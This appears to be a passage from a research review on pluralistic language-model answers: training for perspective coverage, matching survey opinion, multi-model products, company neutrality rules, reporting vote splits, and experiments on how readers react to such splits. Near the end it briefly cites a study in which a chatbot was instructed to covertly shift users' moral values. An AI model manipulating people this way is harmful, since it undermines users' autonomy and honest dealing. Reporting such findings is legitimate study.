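Developers can train a model directly to cover more perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used a collection of everyday situations, each with at least five reference perspectives. Their model lists perspectives on a situation and then summarises them for the user. A program scores the list mainly on coverage, the share of the reference perspectives that it matches, and uniqueness, the share of the listed perspectives that are distinct from one another. Suppose there are five reference perspectives and the model lists four. If three match different reference perspectives and the fourth repeats one of those three, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. The reward is a weighted sum of the two, plus a small amount for following the required format.

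Deciding what counts as a match was difficult because sentences about the same situation share so many words that one vague perspective can resemble several references. The program therefore hides words that come from the question and pairs a perspective with a reference only if each is the other's closest match. It then removes both so neither can count twice.

Training raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 17 to 47 out of 100 on an automatic test of how fully the replies expressed the reference perspectives. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised its score to 27. The trained model also outscored an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters. A single reply can therefore convey much more disagreement than models normally include, without sampling or voting.

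But a model generated the references, which people then reviewed, so a high score is weaker evidence than a high OvertonScore that real people would feel represented. Fu and colleagues' reward also doesn't account for how many people hold a view or how good the evidence for it is. A model that learns to give at least five perspectives on everything might give five on whether vaccines work, and the reward wouldn't discourage this.

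### Training models to match a population

Distributional training would let a developer estimate how people divide on a question that no pollster has asked. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, using the share of respondents who chose each answer as soft labels. For example, when asked what priority the government should give to increasing education spending, about 54% of respondents said a top priority, 34% said important but not top, 8% said lower, and 4% said it should not be done.

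On survey questions left out of training, the average distance between the model's answer shares and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. Using the best single temperature for the untrained model reduced the distance only to 0.17. Temperature can spread out a model's answers, but it can't change which answer is most common, so it can't correct a model that ranks the answers differently from the public.

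Whether success on one topic carried over to another depended on how closely the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. The model did much worse on open-ended questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something people read besides books. Even after training, none of its answers matched the public's on about 20% of the new questions, down from 30% before training. The models trained on the game-show questions also lost much of their ability to write creatively, which Jo takes as a sign that the side effects of such training are hard to predict.

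A chatbot built on the survey model could report an estimate of public opinion beside its own answer, which would address cases where its sampled answers agree but people are divided. Jo's results support this only for multiple-choice questions close to those in an existing survey, and only for the population that survey covered, so they don't show that it would work for a request such as advice about a partner's messages.

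### What Model Council shows

Some products already report disagreement among models. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council, which sends a question to three models from different companies. *Perplexity Launches Model Council to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models* describes the feature as automating what advanced users already did by hand. Another model reads the three replies and writes one combined answer that shows where they agree and where they differ, according to Castellano's Perplexity help centre page, *What is Model Council?*

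This is closer to giving both views with reasons than to a vote, and it keeps information that a majority vote among the three models would discard. The help page's advice about interpreting the results is more doubtful. It tells users to "move forward with confidence" where the models converge, and recommends the feature for career moves and major purchases as well as for checking facts. Agreement is some evidence on factual questions, although Kohli's nine models were unanimous and wrong more often than independent judges would have been. Agreement about a career move may mean only that the models share a preference. If nine in ten models give the same advice, three chosen at random will all agree about 70% of the time, regardless of how divided people are on the question.

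Castellano advises users to research a question further when the models disagree. This suits factual disputes, but in a dispute about values, more research may only clarify what the user has to decide.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a single answer

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, with the rules reorganised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is respect for people's freedom to form their own views, according to a Taiwanese news report, which adds that models should stay objective by default (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but a model should not adopt one by guessing what the user would like. OpenAI acknowledged that its models don't yet fully follow the new rules. A blog post, *OpenAI Updates Its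 Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, the assistant should generally answer a question about whether euthanasia should be legal by describing the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives, without taking a stance. It should give the strongest arguments for each significant position, with attention in proportion to the position's acceptance and the evidence for it. To avoid false balance, it should state plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong, and answer "yes, of course" when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The rules treat personal decisions similarly. In one example, a user wonders whether a relationship is over, and OpenAI counts answering the question for them as a violation.

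Anthropic sets out its general rules for its models in *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Its more specific instructions on politics date from November 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that they tell Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, to use neutral terms, and to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view well enough that its supporters would accept the description as their own. In Anthropic's own evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness. A reply can treat two sides equally and still leave out other views, so the score doesn't show what share of people's views Claude covers.

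Both companies' rules come closest to the both-views rule and are hard to combine with majority voting. If a model follows OpenAI's rule on euthanasia, none of its fifteen samples contains a verdict to count, so a developer who wants a vote has to override the rule by demanding a choice. The rules also apply to what the model writes, while separate software counts the votes. OpenAI's honesty rule forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding, and an 8 to 7 vote seems to be such information. But the model that wrote the winning sample doesn't receive the count, so only the developer can disclose it.

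### A minimum report

The failures of the six rules suggest what a report of a vote on a contested value question has to contain. For the partner's messages, it could read:

> We asked one AI model fifteen times, "Is it wrong to read your partner's messages if you suspect an affair?" and required it to choose "wrong" or "not wrong". It chose "wrong" eight times, and the main reasons given were that reading the messages breaches your partner's privacy and that you could still ask directly. It chose "not wrong" seven times, and the main reasons given were that the suspected deception is more serious than the breach of privacy and that your health may be at risk. These counts don't measure how people would answer.

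Showing the vote counts lets readers distinguish an 8 to 7 split from a 15 to 0 one. The counts should be given as whole numbers rather than percentages, since "53%" could mean 8 votes of 15 or 533 of 1,000. A result of 8 of 15 is compatible with an underlying share anywhere from about 30% to 75%, while 533 of 1,000 is compatible with one between 50% and 56%.

The report identifies who or what voted because fifteen samples from one model, fifteen different models and fifteen people are evidence of different things. If several models voted, it should list them so readers can see whether they are closely related. If people voted, it should state who they were and how the researchers found them. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies of Overton pluralism that checked their results against a defined group of people, and none that did so for particular countries or subgroups.

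The report should include the prompt's wording, because van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changing the wording can shift a verdict more than rerunning the same prompt does. It should also list the answer options, since these can affect the verdict too, especially if "it depends" was not among them.

The reasons make the split useful to the reader. They should come from the sampled answers on each side, and a developer should check them for factual errors first, so that the report doesn't present a mistake as a moral view.

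If all fifteen samples agree, there is no second set of reasons to print. The developer then has to look for human disagreement another way, such as by checking a survey on the same question or asking the model for the best case against its own answer. The model's response can show that an opposing argument exists, but only evidence from people can show how many of them accept it.

Reporting disagreement isn't enough when a system has to act, and Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregating preferences is useful when a system must choose. A moderation system, for example, may have to remove a comment on a vote of 8 to 7. It can still store the same four items with the decision and show them to the person who wrote the comment, who could then cite the seven dissenting answers in an appeal.

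## Experiments on how readers respond to a reported split

A reader told that an answer won by eight votes to seven learns that the question is contested, but also learns which side won, and that alone may push them towards it. Either effect will change some readers' minds, so counting how many changed doesn't show whether the report informed readers or just swayed them towards the majority.

No published experiment appears to have tested a chatbot that reports a vote over its own answers to a moral question. The closest experiment showed people how others had voted on moral dilemmas. Several other experiments gave people conflicting advice from AI systems, mostly on questions with correct answers.

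### Showing people how strangers voted

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised experiment with 2,159 people. The researchers took 135 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used, including one from a poster who had not told a partner about being a millionaire. Reddit users had posted 54,827 verdicts on them, which the researchers sorted into "at fault" and "not at fault". They favoured close cases, so on 105 of the dilemmas the minority verdict had at least 30% of the votes.

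Each participant read two dilemmas. For each one, they gave a verdict and rated their confidence on a four-point scale, saw one of four screens, and then answered again. The screen depended on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned them:

- The split: the shares of Reddit users who agreed and disagreed with the participant's verdict.
- Certainty: the share of users on each side who sounded certain, as judged by a language model from their comments.
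- Both of these together.
- Control: a task of choosing a topic label for the dilemma, with nothing about other people's views.

The displays showed 100 human figures, coloured by verdict or shaded by certainty, with the percentages and a short description. For example, a participant might see that 48% of users blamed the poster and 88% of those were certain, while 52% did not blame them and 65% of those were certain. All the votes came from people, not models, and no display included an argument for either side.

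A judgment counted as weakened if the participant changed their verdict or kept it with less confidence, and as strengthened if they kept it with more confidence. Participants who started at the top of the confidence scale couldn't become more confident, so the strengthening rates cover only the 1,924 of 4,318 judgments that started below the top.

| Display | Weakened | Verdict changed (included in weakened) | Strengthened |
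|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 6.6% | 25.6% |
| Split | 15.9% | 8.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 20.9% |

Showing the split tripled both the weakening and the strengthening of judgments, although 72% of judgments among participants who saw it didn't change. The direction of change depended largely on whether participants were in the majority or the minority. Those who learned that they were in the minority weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time and strengthened them 14.4% of the time, compared with 7.9% and 35.1% for those in the majority.

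The researchers couldn't randomly assign people to the minority, and those who gave an unusual verdict may have been less sure of it to begin with. The control group limits how much that lower confidence could explain. About 41% of judgments in the split group were minority ones. If the control group had a similar share, and all of its weakened judgments were minority ones, only about 13% of its minority judgments would have weakened.

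Participants could also explain their second answer. About a third of the explanations from people who saw only the split mentioned it. One person wrote that seeing the audience divided almost evenly left them a little uncertain, while another wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." People who tend to depend on others when making decisions weakened their answers more often than average. People with more intellectual humility, a readiness to accept they might be wrong, both weakened and strengthened their answers more often than average.

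### One's own side's certainty and the other side's

When participants saw only how certain each side was, both sides' certainty affected whether they weakened their opinions. They did so 18.5% of the time if their own side was less certain than the other, and 5.3% of the time otherwise. When participants could also see the split, they still weakened their opinions less if their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty had no clear effect.

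Chen and colleagues call this asymmetry double-edged because confident allies may help a minority keep a good judgment or a bad one. In the raw figures, though, having confident allies mostly helped people in the majority. Their weakening rate was 4.0% when their side was at least as certain as the other and 11.7% when it was less certain. For people in the minority, the rates were 18.1% and 20.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

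The evidence for the asymmetry is also weaker than it seems. In the fitted model, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of one's own side's certainty runs from 0.72 to 2.61 in size, and the interval for the other side's runs from −0.47 to 1.44. The intervals overlap, so the two effects could be equally large, even though only the first interval excludes zero.

### From Reddit votes to model votes

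The fitted model gives a rough estimate of how readers might respond to an 8 to 7 split. When participants saw only the split, each additional ten percentage points of opposition multiplied the odds that their view weakened by about 1.6. Starting from the control group's 5.3%, the model implies that about 15% of readers who agree with the eight would weaken their view, as would about 18% of those who agree with the seven. A close count would therefore unsettle both sides about equally, so it would matter less that a second vote might put the other side ahead.

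A lopsided count is riskier because it could put strong pressure on people whose view half the public shares. Models averaged roughly 91% agreement on STAR's evenly split scenarios. If readers saw that figure and treated a model's samples like Reddit users, the same calculation implies that about 56% of those who disagreed with the model would weaken their view, compared with 16% if they had seen that people were evenly divided. The 56% is very rough because few of the dilemmas in the experiment were so one-sided. A note that the counts don't measure public opinion might reduce the pressure, but Chen and colleagues didn't test one.

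The experiment also had no group that saw only the winning verdict. It compared showing the split with showing nothing about other people's views, whereas a developer has to choose between showing the split and showing only the winner. Every participant also gave a verdict before seeing the votes, but a chatbot user often asks before making up their mind and may be easier to influence.

### Advice from several AI systems

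Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied how 348 people responded to AI advisers that sometimes disagreed. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Each participant answered 50 questions of one kind, reading advice from one, three or five AI advisers before giving a final answer to each. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right on exactly 35 of the 50 questions, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

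On two of the three tasks, people were more accurate with three advisers than with one. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one on any task. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the majority of a five-adviser panel switched to the majority's answer.

| Panel's vote | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
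| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Sasahara and colleagues' model predicts that larger panels will split more often. They cite this experiment as evidence that a single dissenter reduces conformity and that wider disagreement causes confusion. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good, because the drop from the first row to the second was significant for reoffending and dating, though not for income.

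The evidence that a split confuses people is weaker. After a 3 to 2 vote, people's accuracy didn't improve, their confidence fell on two of the tasks, and some wrote that the disagreement had confused them. But overall, people with five advisers didn't rate the advice as significantly more confusing than people with one did. Accuracy may have failed to improve partly because 3 to 2 majorities are unreliable. By Condorcet's formula, if the advisers erred independently, such a majority would be right only 70% of the time, compared with 93% for 4 to 1 and 99% for 5 to 0. Participants were already right 64% of the time without advice, so it may have been sensible to ignore many of the narrow majorities.

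Disagreement among advisers made participants less likely to follow the majority, whether it was right or wrong. In the income task with three advisers, participants who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong and 60% of the time when two were. Participants who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers were right and 46% of the time when two were.

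*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports the same trade-off. In its first experiment, 428 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from a model that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. Some participants also saw another person's opinion, which made them less likely to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. Second opinions from another AI had similar effects.

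Agreement can influence people even when it carries no information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI adviser combined an assessment based on an image with one based on a list of attributes. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 46.5% of the time if the assessments disagreed but only 31.2% if they agreed. The paper concludes that seeing agreement made people less likely to correct wrong advice, while seeing conflict did not make them more likely to correct it. Readers may therefore need more help interpreting a vote of 15 to 0 than one of 8 to 7.

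Two experiments come closer to contested value questions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people discussed two social topics with one, three or five AI agents. Groups of agents made people feel more pressure to agree with the majority, and younger participants were more easily influenced. By contrast, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure, with average ratings of 1.1 to 1.6 on a 0-to-6 scale, even though they often changed their answers when a panel was unanimous. People may not notice how much a majority affects them, so their own reports aren't enough to measure its influence.

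*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) gave people answers to moral dilemmas that contradicted their own, from either a group or an AI model. In interviews, one participant who saw the AI's answers dismissed the AI as "a soulless machine". Another, whose AI also gave reasons, agreed that it knew more about morality than they did. The interviews can't show how common either reaction was, but they suggest that people may respond differently to votes when they come with arguments.

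### Whether showing uncertainty reduces trust

Developers may worry that users who see a divided vote will stop trusting the system. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, tested something close to this by showing people repeated samples from one model. Nineteen people, nearly all graduate students, saw both a display with one GPT-4 answer to a question and a display with ten at once. They rated their trust in the model after each display.

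The study found no significant difference in trust, but it had so few participants that it could easily have missed one. Comments from people with factual questions suggest that trust depends on whether the answers agree. One took similar answers as a sign that the model was reliable, and another expected to trust it less if its answers often conflicted. People who asked for advice on work-life balance were more open to disagreement. Only a handful of people got that question, but the contrast makes sense, since different pieces of advice can all be useful while conflicting factual answers can't all be true.

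*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a larger effect, measured by how often participants gave the same answer as a model. They did so 85% of the time when the model's responses were consistent and 62% of the time when they were inconsistent. Among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines, the rate for inconsistent responses was 57%. How a product describes its model may therefore affect how much users discount an inconsistent answer.

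Relying less on inconsistent answers may help users facing a contested question. Participants in the same study agreed with the model more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so in many cases they would have done better to trust it less. A developer who wants users to follow the product's advice may still see the drop from 85% to 62% as a failure.

Readers may also misunderstand the AI's position. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the stance people thought an AI had taken often differed from its actual stance. Researchers would need to check that readers understood a reported split before testing whether it changes trust. In the same study, the AI's answers strengthened people's beliefs less on questions of opinion than on fact-checking. None of these trust experiments gave people a numerical vote count.

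### What a good response would be

On factual questions, researchers can judge readers' confidence by its calibration. For example, well-calibrated people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Value questions have no answer key to check against, and if they have no correct answer at all, calibration is undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore do not claim that people's revised judgments were better than their original ones.

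Even on a value question, a reader's estimate of how many people disagree can be checked against a survey. Researchers could ask readers for this estimate before and after showing them the vote. This would show whether readers mistake a model's 15 to 0 vote for public agreement. Chen and colleagues recorded verdicts and confidence, but not these estimates.

Another sign of a good response is that readers understand the other side better. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding, asked users to rate how well they understood why people with different opinions felt that way. People can overrate their own understanding, so a stricter test would have readers write out the opposing case and its supporters judge the result, like the Ideological Turing Test that Anthropic sets for Claude. A vote count alone could hardly help readers pass this test, because it contains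 no reasons. About 4% of Chen and colleagues' participants mentioned learning, reflection or insight in their feedback, but nobody tested what they had learned.

Researchers can also ask people on both sides to judge the report. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), Americans rated AI responses on 20 political issues. On every issue, at least one response averaged above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". A score of 0.60 is mild approval, and the finding covers only the best response on each issue. Approval doesn't show that readers learned anything, but a report that one side finds unfair probably won't help that side understand the other.

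A new judgment should also hold up after further thought. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) recorded people's policy views at three points as they reflected on an issue and then discussed it in groups. It treated a change of view as neither good nor bad in itself, because the change could come from careful thought or from steering by the AI. Chen and colleagues took their second measurement immediately after the display, so the changes they found may have faded within a day.

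A better test of stability than persistence alone is whether people keep their new judgment after hearing the opposing reasons and learning what changed their mind. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports lasting effects even though the chatbot was instructed to push people's moral ratings in a particular direction without telling them.

The remaining criterion is independence from the majority. Someone who learns that many thoughtful people disagree has reason to think again, but on a contested value question the larger side isn't right just because it is larger. The gap between 27.3% and 7.9% in Chen and colleagues' experiment measures how sensitive people were to being outnumbered, but it doesn't separate those who reconsidered the dilemma from those who just adopted the majority view.

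Researchers could use near-even model votes to measure how much readers follow the winning verdict, without deceiving anyone. Repeated fifteen-sample votes on such a question often produce opposite winners, so researchers could show some readers a real 8 to 7 vote for "wrong" and others a real 8 to 7 vote for "not wrong", with the same reasons for each side. If they assigned readers at random, any difference between the groups' final verdicts would show how much readers were following the winner. A third group could see only the winning verdict, to test whether publishing the count makes readers more independent.
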